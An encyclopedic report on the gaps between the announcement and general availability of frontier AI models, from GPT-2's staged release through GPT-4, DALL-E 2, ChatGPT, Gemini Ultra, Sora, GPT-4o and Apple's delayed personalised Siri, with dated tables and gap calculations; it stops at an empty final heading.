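# Gaps between the announcement and the general availability of frontier AI models

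## The dates in a model's life and how a gap is measured

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models often announce a model weeks or months before most people can use it. They release some models first to paying subscribers or in certain countries, and they never release others. A claim about what AI could do in March 2023 can therefore refer to models that existed inside a laboratory, models a company had shown on its website, or models the public could use. Distinguishing these requires a set of dates for each model and a rule for counting the days between them.

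A frontier model is one of the strongest general-purpose models of its time. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53, which became law in September 2025, describes frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers models that suit a wide range of tasks and whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A fixed threshold suits a statute because a company can check whether it has crossed it. For a history that begins in 2019, it works better to compare models with others of their time, since that year's frontier models are small by present standards.

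### From the end of training to general availability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, divides development into stages that overlap in practice. In pre-training, developers train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Finally, they build it into a product with an interface, content filters and tools such as web search.

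The "end of training" is an imprecise date, because a developer may give the month the main training run finished and then keep changing the model for half a year.

Developers can start using a model internally long before the public hears of it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that staff use some models before the public does, while other models may never be released outside the developer. Anthropic appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before release, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5. Scholars disagree about which kinds of internal use count as "internal deployment", but none of their definitions requires an announcement.

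The announcement is the developer's first official public statement that a named model or feature exists. Rumours and leaks do not count. The developer may then offer a limited preview to users it chooses, or open a waitlist that anyone may join and admit people from it over time. General availability begins when any member of the public in a country the developer serves can use the model, free or at a listed price, without having to be chosen. Developers skip some of these steps and occasionally reverse them.

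### Deployment, release and the two frontiers

Reporters use "release" for almost any of these events. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that people easily confuse release with deployment. Deployment means putting a finished AI system to use, which can happen entirely within the developer's offices. Release means making the model itself available for others to build on, study or modify. The 2026 edition lists two forms of release. A developer can publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for download, or give access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a programmer's software send requests to the model on the developer's servers.

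A company can therefore deploy a model to millions of people through a chat app while releasing it to hardly anyone, or deploy it to its own engineers without releasing it at all.

The public frontier is the strongest capability that the public can use on a given date. The internal frontier is the strongest capability that exists inside any developer on that date, released or not. The internal frontier is always at least as advanced as the public one, because developers also have every capability they release. The size of the gap is much harder to establish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess.

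### Counting the days

The gap is the number of days from announcement to general availability. Written out, with the conditions that affect it:

gap (feature, route, user) = date of general availability for that feature, route and user − date on which the developer announced the feature

The date a model becomes available can depend on the route (the app, the API or a partner's service) and on the user's country and subscription. A subscriber in one country may have a gap of zero while a non-subscriber in the same country, or a subscriber abroad, is still waiting. A model therefore has a separate gap for each combination of route, country and subscription that opens on a different date, and a single figure for "the gap" is usually the shortest of these.

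When a date is vague, the gap should be reported as a range. If a developer names only a month, the first and last days of that month set the limits of the range. If a feature reaches users over two weeks, the start and end of the rollout set them. A model that has not reached general availability has an open gap, for which only a minimum length is known. Leaving open gaps out of an average makes it too low, because the longest gaps are excluded.

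### GPT-4

The dates for GPT-4, the successor to the model behind OpenAI's chat app ChatGPT, are unusually well documented. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document, training finished in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month to look for dangerous behaviour. It announced the model on 14 March 2023. OpenAI did not give the exact day training ended, so the gap between the end of training and the announcement was between 195 and 225 days.

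The model changed during that time. The system card compares an early version, "GPT-4-early", with "GPT-4-launch", which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and avoid harm. OpenAI was still testing the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before the announcement. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-4*, reports that the company's safety work made the model 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. OpenAI had also been using GPT-4 internally for programming, sales, customer support and content moderation.

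Some of the public had already used the model without knowing it. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft confirmed that the preview of its new Bing search engine had been running for five weeks on a version of GPT-4 customised for search (Virtualization Review, *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'*, 2023). That puts first outside use around 7 February, before OpenAI had officially named the model. Fortune (2023) described Bing as an early, prominent and glitchy introduction to generative AI for many consumers.

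On 14 March, access to GPT-4 depended on the type of user. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the app, could send it text immediately, up to a usage cap. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained". Users of the free version had no access, though OpenAI hoped "at some point" to offer them some queries. Programmers had to join a waitlist for the API, and OpenAI invited a first group from it that day.

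The API opened more widely on 6 July, according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023). By then millions of developers had asked for access. Despite its title, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* describes an opening limited to existing customers with a history of successful payments. New developers would have to wait until the end of the month. The opening also covered only the standard version of the model, not the version that could take in about 50 pages of text at a time, which OpenAI had offered to a limited group in March.

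Image input took longer. OpenAI presented the feature in the March announcement of GPT-4, but only one partner had access: Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind and low-vision people. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that this pilot began in March with nearly 200 testers and had grown to 16,000 by September, and that more than a thousand other testers tried the feature over three months. Testers complained of basic errors, including a menu item that did not exist, and noticed that the model got better at reading text in images during the trial. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. The version released to the public was therefore more accurate and more restricted than the one first tested.

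The public rollout of image input began on 25 September 2023. OpenAI promised it to Plus and business subscribers within two weeks in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). Developers got image input on 6 November through a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision* confirms the date.

| Feature | Route and users | Date | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Bing preview, model not named | about 7 February 2023 | about −35 |
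| Text | ChatGPT, Plus subscribers | 14 March 2023 | 0 |
| Text | API, existing paying developers | 6 July 2023 | 114 |
| Text | API, new developers | by 31 July 2023 (planned) | up to 139 |
| Images | ChatGPT, Plus and business subscribers | 25 September to 9 October 2023 | 195 to 209 |
| Images | API, as a "preview" in GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 237 |
| Images | API, as "generally available" in GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 392 |

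The last two rows show why a developer's label is a poor guide to general availability. In November 2023 OpenAI called image input in the API a preview, but developers could already use it at a published price, which meets the definition of general availability. OpenAI called it "generally available" 155 days later, when it released an improved GPT-4 Turbo (The Decoder, 2024). In July 2023 OpenAI had done the opposite, using the label up to 25 days before new developers could get access.

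Microsoft's cloud service, a third route, had its own release dates. It began a public preview of GPT-4 Turbo with image input in December 2023. Neowin's *Microsoft says GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is generally available on Azure OpenAI* reported that, at general availability, customers could deploy the model in only two of the service's regions, one in Sweden and one in the eastern United States.

Which figure to use depends on the question. The gap was zero days for someone willing to pay to try GPT-4, 114 days for an established software company that wanted to build a product on it without an invitation, and at least 195 days for someone who wanted to do everything OpenAI had described on 14 March.

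### Two opposite errors

One error is to count a capability as part of the public frontier when a developer has only shown it. OpenAI's March post introduced GPT-4 as a model that takes images and text, but a subscriber who opened ChatGPT that evening could only send it text. OpenAI did state further down in the post that image input was "not publicly available". A reader who remembered only the demonstration would have overrated the available technology for more than six months, and for longer still with OpenAI's video generator Sora, which the company first showed in February 2024. A forecaster who makes this mistake expects practical effects, such as new products or changes in work, before anyone has the tool that would cause them.

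The opposite error is to assume that the best public model is the best that exists, which makes forecasts start too low. In late 2022, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which scored around the bottom 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. GPT-4 scored around the top 10%. OpenAI found that exam results came mainly from pre-training and that later fine-tuning with human feedback did not raise them. So a model that could pass the exam comfortably had probably existed since August 2022, while the public was drawing conclusions about AI and the law from one that failed it.

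The first error can last only as long as the gap between announcement and general availability, and anyone can correct it by opening the app to see whether the feature is there. The second begins before any announcement. For GPT-4, that earlier period lasted at least 195 days, longer than the wait for the API, and nobody outside the company could have measured it at the time. Such a period may never end if a laboratory keeps a model to itself. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. One predicted that companies would hold back their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on their outputs. Others saw pressures to release the models, including the need for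 revenue and a culture of boasting. Twenty people are a small sample, but their reasons suggest that the gap between the best internal models and the best public ones depends as much on business incentives as on how long testing takes.

Outsiders have few ways to check on AI systems that developers use internally. Developers usually describe a system's capabilities when they release it to the public, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether internal systems go through the same assessment. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could compel developers to provide it. Anthropic, itself a developer, acknowledges the lack of visibility in the summary of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: "Today, the world can’t see what’s going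 on inside AI labs." The paper proposes figures that companies could publish, such as the share of AI research that AI performs.

Developers have begun to publish a few such figures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text at the end of its first training stage. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published that company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), remarking that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Pretraining loss is measured before post-training, and so before the model has most of what users would recognise as skill in science or programming. The evaluation group METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).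 METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

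## Staged release and waitlists, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI spent four years experimenting with ways to delay or limit access to its models before it opened a waitlist for GPT-4. It started in 2019 with GPT-2, which it announced but initially declined to release in full.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short opening for a page or more. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version with 124 million parameters (a figure it first gave as 117 million), but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI knew that some researchers could build their own copy, but hoped to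 limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks. It said it was "not sure" that withholding the model was "the right decision today".

OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May 2019, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. That month it released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. A 774-million-parameter version followed in August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

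Between these steps, four research organisations studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI. In its August follow-up, OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found hand-picked GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. By November Cornell had credibility scores out of 10 for each size: 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

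That last finding is weak because OpenAI could not monitor models downloaded to users' own computers, and the public had only had the smaller versions. The credibility scores came from a partner with private access, so they did not depend on public release. The staged release gave OpenAI more time, but it produced little of the evidence that the company cited at the end.

Critics accused OpenAI of courting publicity and hindering research. The decision did draw attention. When the final version came out, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) used the phrase "too dangerous to release", which did not appear in OpenAI's February post. OpenAI disclosed that it had chosen its published samples by hand and that even on familiar topics only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable, but readers could not test the full model themselves.

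The complaint about research has firmer support. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By the time the public got the full GPT-2 in November, other developers had released larger language models. Withholding the weights did little to stop well-funded laboratories, while researchers who could not afford to train a copy had to rely on OpenAI choosing them as partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board pick the early users in a staged release, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

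In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI later described the episode as a product of "outsized caution". Anthropic still relied on the argument from misuse when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in a paper in May 2020. On 11 June it opened a private beta of its API. The API kept the model on OpenAI's servers, so the company could monitor customers and cut them off, which it could not do with a downloaded model. OpenAI (2020) gave two further reasons for choosing an API: it brought in revenue, and most smaller companies could not afford to run such large models. The beta was free for the first two months, but only for "qualified customers", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*.

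After a developer gained access, OpenAI still reviewed each application they built before it went live. One key factor was how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered software that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially susceptible to misuse.

OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API by September 2020, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). The following March, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 apps used the model and that it produced 4.5 billion words a day. The waitlist ended on 18 November 2021, between 536 and 566 days after the paper. OpenAI (2021) said progress on safeguards had made this possible, such as a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. Developers still had to live in a supported country, and Cuba, Iran and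 Russia were not supported, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

OpenAI learned things from the beta that it could not have learned from GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but also encountered spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped output length to make disinformation harder, then found in a pilot that the caps had little effect on violations.

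### DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes realistic images from a written description, on 6 April 2022. The same day, Kahn (2022) reported in *Move over, Photoshop* that OpenAI was sharing the system only with screened testers. OpenAI then added users in steps, which it documented better than it had for GPT-3.

| Model | Date | Who could use it | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | Approved developers | Not given |
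| GPT-3 | 25 March 2021 | Approved developers | Tens of thousands |
| GPT-3 | 18 November 2021 | Any developer in a supported country | Tens of thousands |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | Screened testers | 200 |
| DALL-E 2 | 18 May 2022 | People from the waitlist | Up to 1,000 more each week |
| DALL-E 2 | 20 July 2022 | People from the waitlist | 1 million invitations over the coming weeks |
| DALL-E 2 | 28 September 2022 | Anyone who signed up | More than 1.5 million |
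| DALL-E 2 | 3 November 2022 | Anyone who signed up | More than 3 million |

The July figure comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). At the rate set in May, inviting a million people would have taken 19 years. Michigan Public (2022) found it unclear whether DALL-E would ever be fully available to the public. Ten weeks after the beta announcement, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported that anyone could sign up and start immediately. The gap between DALL-E 2's announcement and its general availability was 175 days.

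A developer's miniature imitation of DALL-E 2 spread widely online in June, while only a small group of users had access to the real system, according to Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022). People who judged image generation by the imitation would have underrated it.

OpenAI also changed the system while people waited. By July it had made its filters more accurate, blocked uploads of realistic faces and likenesses of public figures, and adjusted the system to show a more diverse range of people. It later added a tool for extending an image beyond its original borders. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited real-world use with improving the safety systems enough for wider release. Competition may have mattered too, since in August Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator that anyone could download.

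### What a waitlist does

A waitlist lets a developer choose how fast to add users and watch what each group does before admitting the next. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images after six weeks. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, there would have been fewer than 450 confirmed violations. OpenAI closed the accounts responsible, tuned its filters and began admitting people from the waitlist.

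A small test group can reveal common problems but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose one person in 10,000 would try to make a certain kind of harmful image. A group of 200 testers would have about a 2% chance of including such a person, while a million users would include about 100. If none of the 200 testers caused trouble, OpenAI could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of similar people would. The people on the waitlist were probably not similar to the testers, because OpenAI had picked artists, researchers and others it trusted for the first group.

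A waitlist also limits the demand for computing power:

computing load = number of users × requests per user × computing per request

A developer can limit the number of users with a waitlist and the number of requests per user with quotas. OpenAI used both for DALL-E 2. From July, new users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, with one credit covering four images from a prompt. In late September, 1.5 million users were making about 2 million images a day. By early November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), 3 million users were making 4 million a day. Users averaged about 1.3 images a day on both dates, so the load grew in proportion to the number of users.

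OpenAI gave safety as its reason for releasing both GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 cautiously. In 2020 it had cited the cost of running large models as a reason to offer an API, but not as a reason for the waitlist. Scarce computing power is a plausible second motive, and OpenAI did cite limited capacity when it capped the use of GPT-4 in March 2023.

### Google's closed models and a scale of release

Google was more restrictive. It announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, and published papers in 2022 on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and Imagen, an image generator. None of the three was open to the public when Google announced it. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed in June 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, almost nobody outside the company could try the model to judge for themselves. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups in the United States use an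 app with a few restricted LaMDA demonstrations. It did not offer PaLM to outside developers until March 2023, and then only in a limited preview.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI, set out a six-level scale for comparing release decisions in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman placed systems on the scale according to how their developers first released them.

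| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know that the system exists | Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use each version as the developer releases it | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter prompts through the developer's interface | DALL-E 2, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run the model themselves, without all the components behind it | Meta's OPT-175B |
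| Fully open | Download everything, including the training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Greater openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit a system and harder for the developer to control misuse. Solaiman found that releases had become more closed since GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems, while OpenAI restricted access without closing it entirely more often than any other company. She also warned that a developer can cherry-pick what it shows of a closed system, for example by publishing only pictures of animals or human silhouettes.

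This scale has no level for waitlists. Solaiman treats selecting users as a separate choice, which a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Selection works poorly for downloads, because one approved user can pass the files to others. Stability AI had planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first gave people access to a hosted version.

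### ChatGPT

OpenAI announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and opened it the same day, free and without a waitlist. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, reported a million users within five days. After announcing DALL-E 2, OpenAI had waited 105 days before it began to invite a million people. Anyone in a supported country who read about ChatGPT could test the claims within minutes, and OpenAI learned about misuse from the general public instead of a chosen group. OpenAI had already trained a more advanced model, GPT-4, which the public could not yet see.

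Developers could use comparable models before ChatGPT's release, so the common explanation that the public was surprised because such models had been hard to reach is wrong if taken literally. Developers in supported countries had been able to sign up for GPT-3 for 377 days, and the API came with a web page, the Playground, where they could try prompts without building an app. OpenAI had made ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, and other models from that series were already available to developers.

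But a model can be open to anyone who signs up and still reach few people. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) revised the earlier framework to separate release, or whether a component is available, from access, or whether people can use it. Access depends on resources, technical usability and how well the system serves a person's needs, such as the languages it handles. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, but running it takes at least $200,000 worth of chips, whereas a closed model with a simple interface can serve people with no technical training. The paper cites ChatGPT as a model whose design helped it appeal to a wider audience.

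DALL-E 2 and GPT-3 offer a rough test of this idea. DALL-E 2 already had a simple interface and free credits when its waitlist ended, and its number of users doubled in the next 36 days. The public hardly noticed the end of the waitlist for GPT-3, which was still a tool for developers. OpenAI's rules had also discouraged outsiders from building a simple public interface for GPT-3, because in 2020 the company's reviewers saw open-ended apps that answered any prompt as risky.

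Early users were surprised by GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, more than two years before the public was. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* quoted Arram Sabeti, a developer who had just gained access to the private beta: "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future."

Access does not fully explain the reaction to ChatGPT, which was also a better product than the original GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it for dialogue, and developers already overwhelmingly preferred models trained to follow instructions. The improvement would have seemed modest to anyone who had used those models through the API in autumn 2022, but people new to language models saw several years of progress at once.

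## Products demonstrated months before release, 2023 to 2024

Between December 2023 and June 2024, Google, OpenAI and Apple each demonstrated products that took from two months to more than a year and a half to reach the public. The table gives the shortest gap for each. By contrast, OpenAI had released ChatGPT on the day it announced it.

| Product or feature | Announcement | General availability | Gap in days |
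|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 64 |
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 |
| GPT-4o, spoken conversation | 13 May 2024 | 24 September 2024 | 134 |
| GPT-4o, live video during a conversation | 13 May 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 213 |
| GPT-4o, image generation | 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 316 |
| Apple's personalised Siri | 10 June 2024 | after 12 January 2026 | more than 581 |

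### Gemini Ultra

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 as a family of three models. It added the mid-sized model, Gemini Pro, to its chatbot Bard the same day. Ultra, the largest, went only to selected customers, developers and safety experts. Google said it was still fine-tuning Ultra and completing safety checks, and promised a wider release early the following year.

Google stressed the results of Ultra, which beat the previous best scores on 30 of 32 common benchmarks. Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where Google put human experts at 89.8%. Google compared this with GPT-4's 86.4%, but the two models were tested differently. Ultra generated 32 answers to each question and gave the majority answer when enough of them agreed, while GPT-4 answered once when given five worked examples. Google disclosed in its technical report that Ultra scored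 83.7% under GPT-4's conditions. Bard users could not check either Ultra score because Bard ran on Pro.

Google also published a six-minute video in which a person draws a duck, hides a ball under cups and makes hand gestures while Gemini appears to watch and comment aloud. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. The next day the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that there had been no spoken conversation. Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors without help, but the prompt Google described in a post for developers included pictures of all three gestures and a hint that they belonged to a game.

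The model could therefore interpret pictures, but it could not follow live video or decide for itself when to speak, as it had appeared to do in the demonstration.

Gemini Ultra reached the public on 8 February 2024 through a subscription at $19.99 a month. Subscribers could send it text and pictures, but not live video. Developers could first try live video on 11 December 2024, 371 days after the demonstration, with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ultra was obsolete by then. Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro one week after Ultra's release, describing it as about as capable as Ultra and cheaper to run, and at first offered it only in a limited preview.

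### Sora

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that generates video from text, on 15 February 2024, the same day Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI published dozens of clips and promised videos up to a minute long. It gave access to safety testers and to selected artists, designers and filmmakers.

There were early signs that Sora's published clips were better than its typical output. Bloomberg asked OpenAI to run four prompts and got two videos back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack*. In one, a parrot turned into a monkey. OpenAI said its researchers didn't have time to produce the other two. Bill Peebles, one of the researchers, said a user could "definitely" fetch a snack while waiting for a clip. Patrick Cederberg, whose group made one of the best-known early Sora films, estimated that the group had generated about 300 times as much footage as it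 used.

OpenAI had pointed out that Sora made mistakes with physics and consistency. Even so, the filmmaker Tyler Perry said he had called off an $800 million expansion of his studio after seeing Sora's clips, The Decoder reported. The public could not generate clips with Sora for another nine months.

On 9 December, OpenAI released Sora Turbo, a different model from the one it had previewed. *Sora is here* (2024) describes the new version as "significantly faster than the model we previewed in February".

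| | Shown in February 2024 | Shipped in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sora | Sora Turbo |
| Longest clip | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Highest resolution | 1080p | 1080p on the $200 plan, 720p on the $20 plan |
| Time to make a clip | Reportedly up to 10 minutes for one minute of video | Several minutes for 20 seconds at 1080p, in one reviewer's test |
| Who could use it | Selected testers and artists | Adult Plus and Pro subscribers, outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
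| Videos based on pictures of real people | Not offered to the public | A small pilot group only |

The speeds come from Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Sora doesn’t feel like the game-changer it was supposed to be*, which drew on a report in The Information for the early version and on the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee for the later one. They suggest a smaller improvement than OpenAI's wording does. The early version took 10 minutes to make a one-minute clip, or 10 seconds per second of video. The later version took "several minutes" to make a 20-second clip, which is at least 6 seconds per second of video if "several" means at least two. The comparison is rough, since the resolutions may have differed and Brownlee's figure may include time in a queue.

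Many reviewers were disappointed by Sora. Brownlee found that the front and rear legs of moving figures swapped places. A widely shared clip showed a gymnast whose arms, legs and head changed places as she tumbled. The user who posted it also complained that Sora left a cat standing still when given a picture of it and asked to make it run through a field. The Verge complained of extra limbs and distorted objects. Digital Trends found admirers of particular tools, such as one that let a user transfer the movement of a pair of scissors to the head of a crane. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that the model "often generates unrealistic physics" and struggled with complex actions over long durations.

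The 298-day figure understates how long some people waited for Sora. OpenAI stopped accepting new accounts within hours of the launch and gave no date for reopening them, and Europeans did not get access until 2025.

OpenAI's explanations for the delay in releasing Sora changed over time. In February it cited the year's elections and the state of the model. In the autumn its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, cited the need to perfect the model, prevent impersonation and "scale compute". By December OpenAI was still working to make the technology affordable. In November a group of early testers accused OpenAI of "art washing", or using artists to improve its image, and put a working version of Sora online for about three hours before their access was cut off.

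By then, rivals had overtaken Sora in the market. Luma opened its Dream Machine to the public on 12 June 2024, 180 days before Sora's release. Runway opened Gen-3 Alpha to subscribers on 1 July, and the Chinese company Kuaishou made Kling available worldwide on 24 July. Digital Trends judged that many competitors, including Meta's Movie Gen, offered better and faster clips than OpenAI had promised, though Movie Gen was not publicly available either. Shortly before Sora's launch, TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora and other AI video makers look amazing in their demos* complained that Meta and Google were also showing video generators that the public could not try, and suggested that the published clips might be the only ones worth showing.

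OpenAI therefore led only in demonstrations in February 2024. People who wanted to make AI videos that summer had to use another company's product, and a ranking of companies by what they sold would have put OpenAI last.

The public used Sora for 503 days after waiting 298 days for its release. OpenAI replaced the model with Sora 2 in September 2025, but even the most expensive plan limited clips to 25 seconds. Daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half, while the service lost roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI moved Sora's processors to a new model for coding and business customers. It closed the app on 26 April 2026, ending a partnership under which Disney would have invested up to $1 billion, and scheduled the API to close on 24 September.

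### GPT-4o's voice and images

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model trained on text, images and sound together. OpenAI released the model's abilities at different times. ChatGPT users, including free users, began to get its text and image-reading abilities on the day of the announcement.

The live demonstration was mostly about speech. OpenAI staff interrupted the model, asked it to change its tone of voice and had it comment on what a phone's camera saw. OpenAI gave an average response time of 320 milliseconds, close to that of a person in conversation. ChatGPT's existing voice feature passed each remark through three models and took between 2.8 and 5.4 seconds on average. OpenAI said paying subscribers would get an early version of the new voice feature "in the coming weeks".

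Some users thought they already had GPT-4o's new voice mode because the app listed GPT-4o and had a voice button, but the button still started the old feature. Sam Altman had to explain this on social media within days. Anyone who mistook the old feature for the new one and found it slow would have underrated the new model.

In late June OpenAI postponed the first voice tests by a month. It wanted the model to get better at detecting and refusing certain content, and it needed the infrastructure to serve millions of people without delays. A small group of subscribers got access on 30 July, and the rollout to all Plus and Team subscribers outside much of Europe began on 24 September. On 3 July, the French laboratory Kyutai had already let anyone try Moshi, a less capable model that could listen and speak at the same time.

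OpenAI had also restricted the voice feature. The model had sung on request in May, but OpenAI disclosed in its August system card that it had instructed the test version not to sing, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music. Because the model had imitated a tester's voice in rare cases, the company limited it to preset voices and added software to enforce the limit. It had also withdrawn one of the voices, Sky, a week after the demonstration, when the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. Camera and screen sharing followed in December, seven months after OpenAI had demonstrated the camera on stage.

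Image generation took the longest to release and attracted the least notice beforehand. OpenAI's May announcement included, further down the page, sample images made by GPT-4o itself, with long passages of legible text and characters that looked the same from one picture to the next. ChatGPT kept using DALL-E 3, an older and separate model, for 316 more days. Google opened a similar feature in Gemini 2.0 Flash to developers on 12 March 2025, and OpenAI released its own on 25 March. Demand was so high that OpenAI delayed the rollout to free users and limited how many images people could make.

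The public response to GPT-4o's images in March 2025 resembled the one to ChatGPT in 2022. People who had been using DALL-E 3 saw a sudden leap, although OpenAI had published comparable pictures ten months earlier. Those pictures were obscure and did little to correct the impression that the available technology was the best there was. Sora's prominent demonstration, by contrast, had made available technology seem better than it was.

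### Apple's personalised Siri

Apple announced a more personal version of its voice assistant Siri on 10 June 2024. It would draw on a user's messages, emails and calendar, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks across several apps. In Apple's demonstration, an employee asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri combined an email with live flight information to answer. Apple said the features would arrive over the following year.

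In September Apple began selling the iPhone 16 as a phone built for Apple Intelligence, its name for the wider set of AI features. An advertisement showed the actor Bella Ramsey asking Siri for the name of a man she had met at a café months before. The phone went on sale with none of the Apple Intelligence features, and the first ones, such as writing tools, arrived in October without the personalised Siri.

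On 7 March 2025 Apple said that the work would take longer than it had thought and gave a new estimate of "the coming year". It withdrew the advertisement. John Gruber, who had written about the company for two decades, pointed out that Apple had never let journalists try the features or even watch them working in person.

Buyers filed a class action in California on 19 March, arguing that Apple had sold them phones by advertising features that did not exist. In April the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that Apple Intelligence was "available now". Shareholders sued in June, alleging that Apple had misled them about how soon the new Siri could contribute to iPhone sales.

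That month Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple had had a working first version, but it made too many errors, and the company had concluded that it needed to rebuild Siri on a second architecture it had already been designing. He would not give another date until that version was ready for testing. On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would now support the new Siri, which they still expected later that year. By then the gap had reached 581 days.

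### Why a company would announce early

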